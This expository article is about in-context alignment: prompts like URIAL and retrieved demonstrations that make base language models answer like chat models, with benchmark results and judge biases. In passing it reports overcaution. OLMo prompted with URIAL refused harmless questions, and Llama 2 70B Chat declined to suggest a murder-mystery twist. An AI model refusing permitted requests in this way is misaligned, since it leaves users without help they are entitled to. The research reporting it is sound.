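# Which parts of a prompt make a base language model answer like an aligned chat model

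## Base models, chat models and what counts as imitation

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A chat model, also called an aligned model, is a base model trained further on instructions, human preferences or both, so that it answers people as an assistant would. Even without this further training, a base model will often behave much like a chat model if its prompt, the text it has to continue, contains the right material. Researchers call this in-context alignment. It changes the prompt but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

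Prompts that make a base model answer like an aligned chat model usually combine several parts, such as rules of conduct and sample answers. Researchers have removed, swapped and rewritten these parts to find out which ones change the output. They have also had to ask whether the base model has taken on an assistant's way of answering or the prompt has simply supplied what a chat model would have written.

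### How a base model treats a question

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one (the most likely, or a weighted random draw) and adds it to the text, then the model repeats this with the longer text. In pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, the model makes the same kind of prediction on web pages, books, academic papers and code. Its weights are adjusted to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, regardless of whether the text is useful to a reader.

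A base model may not answer a bare question such as "What are some common types of renewable energy?" On the web, an answer may follow a question like that, but so may nine more questions, if the page is a quiz, or a paragraph in which the person asking explains why they want to know. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), base models tend to respond to an instruction by repeating the question, making up additional ones, adding background to it, or answering incoherently or unhelpfully.

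A wrong answer from a base model is therefore ambiguous. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks print wrong answers in order to explain the mistakes, and they found such passages in an open pre-training corpus. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with option C and then explain why C is wrong. Although the answer is wrong, the continuation is a reasonable prediction of text, so an experimenter can learn little from it about whether the model had the right answer available.

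### What further training changes

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. As Chan and colleagues describe it, each training item pairs an instruction with a response that carries it out, special markers separate the two, and only the response tokens count towards the training error. The model learns to predict a successful response after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because nothing else followed that marker in the training data. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected by a rater on standards such as helpfulness and honesty, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

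Tuning can have a large effect. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They still preferred the tuned model's answers when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

### In-context learning and the parts of a prompt

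Those worked examples relied on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, set the terms for such prompts. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations (questions with their answers), a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Larger models gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones.

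A short prompt for in-context alignment might read like this:

> Below are questions from users, with the answers of a helpful and honest assistant. Question: What are the main types of cloud? Answer: Great question! Here are three: 1. Cumulus: puffy heaps with flat bases. 2. Stratus: low grey sheets. 3. Cirrus: thin, high wisps. Question: What are some common types of renewable energy? Answer:

The model starts generating text where the prompt ends. The most likely continuation is now a cheerful numbered list of energy sources, because the text so far looks like a document in which such lists follow questions.

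The markers "Question:" and "Answer:" show where a question ends and an answer starts. They also let the program running the model end the answer when the model writes "Question:" again. Markers for a base model generally have to be ordinary text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given the special markers of a chat template, so a plain "Question:" prefix was used instead.

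The opening sentence of the sample prompt stands in for system rules, which in real prompts run to a paragraph or more and cover tone, honesty and safety. The cloud question and its answer are a restyled demonstration, meaning that somebody has rewritten a plain answer, such as "Cumulus, stratus and cirrus", in the manner of a chat model, with a greeting and a list. This demonstration would stay the same for every new question. A program could instead search a large collection for the question most like the one about energy, perhaps one about fossil fuels, and insert that question and its answer as a retrieved demonstration. The prompt might also contain a summary hint just before the final "Answer:", which condenses a particular chat model's answer to the energy question.

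In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, and performance barely fell across 12 models and a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input to expect and the overall format. An answer in those tasks is one label from a short list, so the finding may not carry over to a 300-word reply, but it gave researchers an early reason to suspect that format matters there too.

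### The assistant prompt of 2021

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) describes an assistant that researchers at the AI company Anthropic made from a base model and a long prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, placed before the user's request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The model ended each reply by producing "Human:", the marker for the other speaker.

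Askell and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response, and measured how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better when given it. Harmlessness also improved, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. They attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. On that reading, the model used the conversations more as evidence of who was speaking than as lessons, and continued in character.

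In the team's tests, contract workers somewhat preferred models with the full prompt to models with a single sample conversation. The team didn't compare either with an unprompted model, because it would rarely keep to the dialogue format or stop where it should. The ratings therefore bear on how long the prompt should be, but they don't measure what a prompt adds over none. The team also expected prompting to have limits, since a prompt might only produce a blend of behaviour already in the training text. For example, a model might seem honest while implying that it can book a flight.

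### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a prompt of a few thousand words can make a base model answer like a chat model, the training that turns one into the other may not add much knowledge either. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the version of this idea that later work debates, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can produce quiz pages, forum arguments and encyclopedia entries. On this view, the helpful reply is another of these formats, and alignment mainly selects it.

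A small set of examples should then be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training. Over 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and raters preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, so tuning on 1,000 examples achieved a lot but left LIMA well short of parity with GPT-4. The experiment also leaves some doubt about where the content of the answers came from, because tuning changed the weights.

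Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so whatever appears in an answer was either available in the model after pre-training or present in the prompt. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tried to make base models reproduce the answers of particular chat models, starting from URIAL, a prompt of about a thousand tokens by Lin and colleagues. They argue that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. This inference is sound only to the extent that we can rule out the prompt as the source of the capacity.

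The superficial alignment hypothesis remains contested, partly because of its wording. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined. Supporters could therefore cite small training sets, small changes to the weights or well-designed prompts, while critics cited tasks on which performance keeps rising with much more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance out of a model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies using prompts or a few examples show that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

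*Represented but misread* (November 2026) supports half of the hypothesis, the claim that alignment exposes what a model learned in pre-training. It compares models' answers with the output of probes, small classifiers that read a judgement off a model's internal activity. Where base models misjudged negated statements that the probes showed they represented correctly, post-training corrected the answers. It hardly changed answers about diverse facts, which were limited by what the model knew, though in one model family, OLMo 3, answers and probes got worse together. The result fits less well with the rest of the hypothesis, because reading a negation correctly is not a matter of format.

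### Good answers, assistant-like answers and one teacher's answers

An experimenter can measure whether a prompted base model's answer to the question about renewable energy is good, whether it resembles the answers of chat models in general, or whether it resembles the answer of one particular chat model. A prompt can improve the answer on one of these measures without improving it on the others.

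Quality usually means a judge score, which is a rating by another language model. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Such a score doesn't compare the answer with a chat model's, so a good encyclopedia entry might do well on most of these criteria.

Judges also respond to things other than quality, and length is the best-documented case. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. This matters for in-context alignment because the answers differ so much in length. In Lake and colleagues' tests on a set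 of contested questions, the base model Llama 2 7B averaged 37 words with a zero-shot prompt, and its chat version averaged 412. Lake and colleagues argue that known judge biases do little harm when one ranks similar systems under a fixed protocol. That is fair for a bias that affects every system alike, but a preference for length favors systems that write longer answers.

Results on length bias in newer judges are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on answer pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) expanded answers to almost three times their length in a way that should have led an unbiased judge to call a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, while GPT-4o was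 close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the 21 judges in the first study, so the results probably differ because of the tests, since a correlation over ordinary answers can miss a preference that appears when answers are padded.

Soumik found that four of the five judges favoured answers with markdown (markup for headings, bold type and lists) over plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76. Two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs. Restyled demonstrations often contain numbered lists, so their judge scores may partly reflect layout.

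General resemblance to chat models means sharing their manner, such as the greeting, the numbered points, the caveat and the closing offer of more help. One test is to compare the answers with those of a chat model that had no part in writing the prompt. Resemblance to a single chat model is a stricter standard. Lake and colleagues call the model to be imitated the teacher and the prompted base model the student. They compare the two mainly by lexical similarity, the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common.

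A high-quality answer can still differ substantially from Llama 2 Chat's. On the contested questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.37 for helpfulness and beat Llama 2 Chat on factuality, 4.65 to 4.26. But the closest of five GPT-3.5 answers had an average similarity of only 0.21 to Llama 2 Chat's answer, compared with 0.36 among Llama 2 Chat's own answers to the same question. Length explains part of this gap, because an answer of about 100 words cannot contain most of the vocabulary of one four times as long.

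### Content leakage

A student model can also resemble its teacher because the prompt contains what the teacher wrote, which is called content leakage. Suppose the teacher's answer on renewable energy covers solar, wind and hydropower, and an experimenter adds the line "mention solar, wind and hydropower" to the student's prompt. The student will mention them, and its lexical similarity to the teacher will rise, regardless of what it has learned about answering like the teacher.

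Real summary hints are longer. One demonstration in Lake and colleagues' prompt happens to use the same question. Its summary runs from solar energy through geothermal and tidal power to "green gas" from waste, and the teacher's answer covers the same sources in the same order, in a numbered list. Given a new question and summary, a student that follows this pattern can expand each point in turn without working out which points the teacher would have chosen. It still has to produce the explanations, layout and tone, which the new summary doesn't contain, so something else must account for any similarity in those respects.

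Leakage also varies in degree. If the student has to answer a question about renewable energy, the teacher's answer about clouds gives it almost no help with the content. The teacher's answer about fossil fuels may include phrases about cost and emissions that the teacher would also use for renewables, and a summary of the teacher's answer about renewables gives the student the outline.

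## Three restyled answers and a set of rules: the URIAL prompt

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models one token at a time to find where tuning had changed the output. They then wrote a prompt, URIAL, meant to make the same changes without tuning. With this prompt, Llama 2 7B scored almost as well as its chat version on their benchmark. Tests on newer and smaller models have since given much more mixed results.

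### Comparing two models token by token

The chat model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and the chat model's preceding tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lin and colleagues recorded η, the rank the base model gave to the token the chat model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if η was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was greater than 3. At a marginal position, a base model that samples from its probabilities might still produce the same token.

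In one example, the chat model answers a question about who created Superman. After "two American comic book", its next token was "artists", with a probability of 48%, just ahead of "writers" at 45%. The base model ranked "writers" first (58%) and "artists" third (13%), so the position counts as marginal. The ranks alone don't show that the chat model was almost as likely to produce "writers".

Across 1,000 questions, the token Llama 2 7B Chat chose was also Llama 2 7B's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% of positions were shifted. Lin and colleagues found similarly low shares of shifted positions when they compared Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on it, and Mistral 7B with Mistral 7B Instruct.

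The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or organise an answer, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The fragment "Rem" was also often shifted, because chat models tend to start a closing reminder with "Remember". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

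The shifts also occurred mostly near the start of an answer. From about the fifth token on, the chat model's token ranked higher than fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and the probability the base model gave it kept rising, approaching 1 towards the end.

The two models had different prompts, however. Llama 2 Chat had its usual system prompt, with instructions about safety and honesty, while the base model had only the question and simple markers. Some of the shift towards cautionary words may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from tuning.

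### The base model was already being led

A more serious limit of these percentages is that the base model never had to write an answer. At every position it continued the chat model's own words, so a wrong prediction at the third token would not have affected its prediction at the fourth. Lin and colleagues noted that a base model can answer fluently once its context includes an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", but a base model on its own doesn't start with such an opening.

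Two models can choose the same token at most positions and still write very different answers. At the average rates for Llama 2 7B, a 300-token answer would contain about 67 positions where the base model's first choice differs from the chat model's. At about 23 of these, the chat model's token isn't in the base model's top three. Many of the 67 come early, where a different word can turn the text into a quiz page or a forum post.

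In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how much a few opening words matter, using a quantity called the branching factor. The branching factor is exp(H/N), where H is the entropy (total uncertainty) of a model's output and N is the output's length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Alignment typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its former value, and sometimes reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

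Yang and colleagues then had the base model Llama 3 70B answer questions from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, they inserted one word from the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. Most of the insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor fell afterwards. This fits the view that a base model can already write like an assistant and needs only a little help to start. It also shows how much the base model benefited in the token comparison from always having the chat model's opening.

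Yang and colleagues also found that base models, like tuned ones, become more predictable as a text grows, even when continuing a string of random characters. When they replaced part of the preceding text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. So the two models may agree late in an answer partly because a long text leaves any language model fewer plausible continuations. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) interprets the decline similarly, as a sign that longer context gradually makes up for the difference between base and tuned models.

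A better test is to let the base model write most of the answer. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) did this in *Nudging*, with the same kind of word-by-word help that Yang and colleagues later used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B solved 10.0% on its own and 46.2% with words inserted from Llama 2 7B Chat. The small chat model alone solved 25.5%, and Llama 2 70B Chat solved 48.5%. In most of their tests, about a tenth of the tokens came from the small chat model.

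This is good evidence that tuning changes little at most positions, and it doesn't depend on an answer that someone else has already written. It also shows that the label "stylistic" fits the inserted words less well. Some of them were openings such as "So, let's", which contain no information about the problem but can decide whether the answer is right, because after them the base model worked through the problem in steps where it would otherwise have guessed.

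### What URIAL contains

If a base model mostly lacks greetings, list markers and words of caution, a prompt might supply them. URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment) is a prompt made up of a set of rules and three demonstrations. It is 671 words (1,011 tokens) long, about a seventh of the length of the assistant prompt that Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2021.

The rules are adapted from the system prompt of Llama 2 Chat. They describe the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with the human's part under "# Query:" and the assistant's under "# Answer:". They also describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. Its answers should be well structured, detailed and engaging, and must not contain anything harmful or false. The assistant may decline to discuss controversial topics.

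In one demonstration, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. The restyled answer opens with "Hello! Absolutely", restates the question as an introduction, and then gives five numbered points, each with a topic, a colon and a few sentences of detail. A closing paragraph sums up and invites further questions. In another demonstration, the assistant has to play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. That answer has the same structure, with six techniques and a reminder to respect the law.

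The remaining demonstration shows a refusal. The user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant offers sympathy, declines, suggests talking to somebody or reporting the theft, and warns about the consequences of violence. Lin and colleagues wanted more than a one-line refusal, to show the base model how an assistant can turn down a request and remain friendly.

They wrote these answers to include the kinds of words that had shifted in the token comparison. The three demonstrations stay the same for every question, so a program can process the prompt once and store the result.

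### The scores of 2023

To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues assembled Just-Eval-Instruct (Just-Eval), a benchmark of 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on the five criteria that Lake and colleagues later adopted. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which were harmful or malicious, on safety. The overall score is the plain average of the six scores.

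The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows. "Plain demonstrations" means sample answers in no particular style, without rules.

| | Zero-shot prompt | Plain demonstrations | URIAL | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 3.32 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.83 | 4.33 | 4.81 | 4.83 |
| Factuality | 3.14 | 3.56 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 2.67 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
| Engagement | 3.09 | 3.23 | 4.65 | 4.70 |
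| Safety | 1.57 | 1.97 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Average | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Words per answer | 162 | 87 | 200 | 247 |

Plain demonstrations closed less than a fifth of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and the chat model, while URIAL closed about nine tenths of it. A prompt with demonstrations retrieved for each question scored between the two, at 3.72. Most of the remaining gap was in safety. On the five other criteria, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the chat model 4.36.

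Safety also makes up about a third of URIAL's advantage over plain demonstrations, which is unsurprising because URIAL contains a refusal and rules against harmful content. The gain on the other five criteria is still large, averaging 0.92 points. But URIAL differs from plain demonstrations in both its rules and the style of its answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. URIAL's answers were also more than twice as long as those that followed plain demonstrations, and a judge that favours length would score them higher. Length alone wasn't enough to raise scores, though, because the zero-shot answers were almost twice as long as those with plain demonstrations and scored lower.

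Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their chat versions did. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and was ahead on all six criteria. Llama 2 70B, in a compressed form, scored 3.33 with a zero-shot prompt and 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for its chat version. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.75. A preference for longer answers can't explain the Llama result, because Llama 2 70B's answers with URIAL were a third shorter than its chat version's. Mistral 7B's answers with URIAL, however, were longer than its chat version's.

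These leads look less impressive in a human comparison of answers to 100 of the instructions, where people called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama 2 70B pairs a tie. They preferred URIAL about twice as often as the chat model (20.0% to 8.9% of pairs for Mistral, 16.5% to 8.4% for Llama 2 70B). On this evidence, the prompted base models were at least as good as the chat models on ordinary requests, and answers whose judge scores differed by 0.1 or 0.2 were usually too similar for people to tell which was better.

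Some of URIAL's advantage came from faults in the 2023 chat models. Asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral 7B Instruct answered no, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that this might be harmful, but the base model with URIAL gave ten.

### One demonstration, eight, or three others

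Lin and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B with only the demonstration about renewable energy, which cut the prompt to 543 tokens. The overall score fell from 4.74 to 4.62, but the model still scored higher than its chat version on helpfulness (4.60 versus 4.50).

The more surprising result in this test is the safety score of 4.88, against 1.50 with the zero-shot prompt, even though the only demonstration left had nothing to do with refusing. Anthropic's 2021 prompt had also made a model less harmful without showing a refusal. URIAL's explicit rules probably account for much of the high score, but a 70-billion-parameter model could evidently follow them without an example of how to do so.

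The smaller Llama 2 7B benefited more from examples of caution. A version of the prompt with eight demonstrations instead of three, adding one each on mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, raised the model's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97. Its other five scores dropped slightly, so the average of all six rose only from 4.33 to 4.37. For Mistral 7B, the average hardly changed, at 4.63 with three demonstrations and 4.62 with eight.

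Mistral 7B scored 4.64 when Lin and colleagues replaced the three demonstrations with three others. The particular questions in the prompt therefore mattered little, at least for this model. This result also makes it unlikely that the prompt worked by supplying facts for the answers. Few of the 1,000 instructions probably had much to do with renewable energy or police interrogations anyway.

### Refusals by OLMo

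The same prompt can work badly with a different base model. Fei and colleagues tried it on three models and had GPT-4o rate the answers to Just-Eval's ordinary and harmful instructions. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.39 and Gemma 2 27B 4.45, but OLMo 7B averaged only 3.25.

Fei and colleagues also ran URIAL on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where each answer is either right or wrong. It raised the average accuracy of Gemma 2 27B from 12.4% to 59.8% but lowered OLMo's from 28.9% to 16.2%. OLMo dropped from 71.0% to 3.1% on commonsense questions, and from 22.4% to zero on a task about whether a flipped coin still shows heads. They found that, with this prompt, OLMo treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused to answer.

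OLMo had apparently copied the style of a refusal without distinguishing which requests to refuse. A rise in safety scores can hide this, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. AI2, the research institute behind URIAL, now recommends two versions of the prompt in its repository, one described as safer and one without a refusal.

### Llama 3 and EuroLLM

Ponce and Etchegoyhen repeated the experiment on newer and smaller models in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025, since revised). They used Just-Eval, the original English prompt and greedy decoding, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Their averages leave out safety, so the Llama 2 7B row in the table below, which comes from Lin and colleagues, is recalculated without it. The last column shows the share of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and the chat version that URIAL closed.

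| Base model | Zero-shot prompt | URIAL | Chat version | Gap closed by URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |

URIAL helped every model, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B it closed only about a third of the gap between the base and chat versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the largest shortfall was in depth, where the chat version scored 4.51 and the prompted base model 3.16. On safety, however, the prompt raised the same base model's score from 1.95 to 4.79, close to the chat version's 4.93.

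EuroLLM, a family of models built for European languages, looks much more like the models of 2023. The near tie at 9 billion parameters is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for URIAL in English. The main comparison gives 4.27, but an appendix gives 4.09, with the same scores as for Spanish on all five criteria in the average. One set is probably a copying error. If 4.09 is correct, URIAL closed about 60% of the gap.

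How close a prompted base model comes to its chat version seems to depend at least as much on the model family, and on what its developers did after pre-training, as on size. Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that small models lose more when they have to rely on a prompt, which is true in absolute terms. From the larger models to the smaller ones, URIAL's average fell by 1.23 points and the chat versions' by 0.72. But the share of the gap that URIAL closed hardly differs between the two Llama models, and it is far larger for EuroLLM 1.7B than for Llama 3.1 8B.

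Averages can also hide useless answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted how often a model generated text without end or wrote code that nobody had requested. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama 3.2 1B wrote unwanted code in 19% of its answers. URIAL cut this to 0.2%, but the share of endless answers rose from 4.75% to 13.4%. For EuroLLM 1.7B, URIAL reduced unwanted code from 23.5% to 0.1% and endless answers from 13.5% to 5.5%. The prompt reliably got these small models to write the right kind of text, but was less reliable at getting them to stop.

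### French, Spanish and Basque

Ponce and Etchegoyhen machine-translated the benchmark and the prompt into French and Spanish, then had people correct the translations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B, and, for Basque, Latxa 3.1 8B.

| | Zero-shot prompt | URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 |
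| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |

The chat versions were ahead in every case, even for EuroLLM, where the scores had nearly tied in English. Ponce and Etchegoyhen take this as evidence that prompting falls further behind tuning outside English. Their scores support this for the zero-shot prompt, which averaged 3.62 over the two models in English and 3.14 in French and Spanish. URIAL's average fell much less, from 4.06 to 3.94, and stayed about level if EuroLLM's lower English figure is correct. The demonstrations helped more outside English, adding 0.80 points to the zero-shot score in French and Spanish and a full point in Basque, compared with 0.44 in English.

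Part of the benefit was that the model replied in the right language, which GPT-4 also rated from 1 to 5. In French and Spanish, the averages were 4.39 for the zero-shot prompt, 4.87 for URIAL and 4.94 for the chat versions. Safety was less consistent across languages. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 4.88 for safety in French but 3.69 in Spanish, even though both prompts used translations of the same rules and the same example refusal.

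### Is preference training the reason?

Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that preference training explains much of the difference between the model families. Meta trained the Llama 3 chat models on human preferences after instruction tuning, while the EuroLLM chat models had only instruction tuning. URIAL came close to EuroLLM's chat versions but fell short of Llama's, as expected if preference training adds something that demonstrations can't.

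They tested the idea by giving the small models preference training, using direct preference optimisation on about 64,000 pairs of responses. Together with URIAL, this raised Llama 3.2 1B from 2.70 to 2.88 and EuroLLM 1.7B from 2.96 to 3.12. Despite these gains, Llama 3.2 1B remained well below its chat version, which scored 4.20. The safety score of Llama 3.2 1B with URIAL also fell from 3.51 to 1.89. The test gives the explanation only weak support but doesn't rule it out, because one round of training on a public dataset may be a poor substitute for what Meta did.

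The results from 2023 are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Llama 2 Chat also had preference training, yet URIAL matched it on everything except safety at 7 billion parameters and overtook it at 70 billion. The chat model's training also can't explain why the prompt helped the newer base model less. Llama 3.1 8B started from a higher zero-shot score than Llama 2 7B and gained only 0.40 points from URIAL, compared with 1.18 for Llama 2 7B. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, which makes small differences between the studies unreliable, but the difference between these gains is large.

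The content of Llama 3's later training may matter more than the method. Fei and colleagues note that Meta used this training to strengthen abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. When they inserted words from Llama 3 8B Instruct into the answers of the base model Llama 3 70B, the pair solved 68.5% of the GSM8K problems, less than the 73.3% that the small chat model solved alone. With Llama 2, the same procedure had nearly doubled the small model's score. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 51.9% without demonstrations, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 41.4% with them. Most of Just-Eval is less demanding than these problems, so better mathematics can't account for the whole gap. But where later training has taught a model to do things that its base version does badly, a prompt made of greetings, numbered lists and disclaimers has much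 less existing ability to bring out.

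## Demonstrations retrieved to match the question

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used a search program to pick new demonstrations for each question, four months before Lin and colleagues published URIAL with its three fixed demonstrations. This greatly raised base models' scores, but the gains are harder to interpret than those from a fixed prompt, because demonstrations on the same subject as the question may leak content into the answer.

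### About nine examples per question

Han used the base versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters. To build the pool of possible demonstrations, Han took 9,716 opening messages from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one, partly to make the style more consistent. Every demonstration in the pool therefore showed how a chat model answers.

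Suppose a user asks, "How do I keep basil alive indoors over winter?" A retriever called Contriever turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks the 9,716 prompts by how close their vectors are to the question's. The answers don't affect the ranking. The closest prompt might be "How often should I water a potted rosemary?", followed by a question about yellow tomato leaves and a request for a list of autumn garden jobs.

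The program works down the ranking and adds each prompt with its answer. It skips examples longer than 500 tokens and stops when the next one would take the total past 3,000, which leaves about 1,000 tokens of Llama 2's context for the new answer. The closest match goes last, so the rosemary example comes just before the question about basil. The words "Here's an example answer:" follow every question, including the final one.

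An average of 9.4 demonstrations fit in this space. Han tested the method on the 300 LIMA test prompts, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4 compare them with answers by DaVinci003. For some models, the comparison also included answers by ChatGPT.

| Model | Wins against DaVinci003 | Wins or draws against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no demonstrations | 11.4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B, random demonstrations | 62.9% | not tested |
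| Llama 2 7B Chat | 75.3% | not tested |
| Guanaco 13B | 76.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, retrieved demonstrations | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 84.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, retrieved demonstrations | 88.5% | 53.7% |

With retrieved demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter base model overtook the smaller Llama 2 chat model but not the one of its own size. It also narrowly beat Guanaco 13B, which other researchers had tuned on about 9,000 Open Assistant examples. This lead is weak evidence that prompting can replace tuning, because Guanaco started from the older Llama 1.

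The prompted 13B model's lead over Guanaco in the last column comes entirely from draws. The prompted model beat ChatGPT in 16.3% of comparisons and drew in 21.7%, while Guanaco won 18.3% and drew 14.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the demonstrations, so the prompted model may have drawn more often because its answers resembled ChatGPT's.

### How much the matching added

Random demonstrations from the same pool raised Llama 2 13B's win rate against DaVinci003 from 11.4% to 62.9%, about three quarters of the total gain. Matching them to the question added another 15.5 points, well beyond the roughly two-point variation between sets of sampled answers. Han concludes that demonstrations should suit the individual question, but most of the improvement evidently came from ten or so chat-model answers on unrelated subjects.

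Part of the 15.5 points may also come from length. On average, 10.8 random demonstrations fitted into the prompt but only 9.4 retrieved ones, so the retrieved ones were probably longer. A base model that imitates longer answers may get higher scores from the judge.

Han didn't test different numbers of demonstrations on the same model. Llama 1 13B, which had room for only 3.2 retrieved demonstrations on average, won 36.7% of its comparisons, but that test used a different model as well as a different number of demonstrations.

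When a user asked for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, the closest match the retriever found was a question about the boiling points of elements. The next four were all requests for poems, including one about an angry banana. The model had to combine the topic with the poetic form and supply the list of elements itself. One of its answers was a rhyming poem with all ten elements, and another was just the list.

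The other request was for brutal insults with swearing. GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused the two closest prompts, a request for a dirty joke and one for help cursing somebody, but had answered the next three normally. The base model sometimes declined and sometimes insulted the user. Han suspects the mixture of demonstrations caused this.

### Retrieved examples against restyled ones

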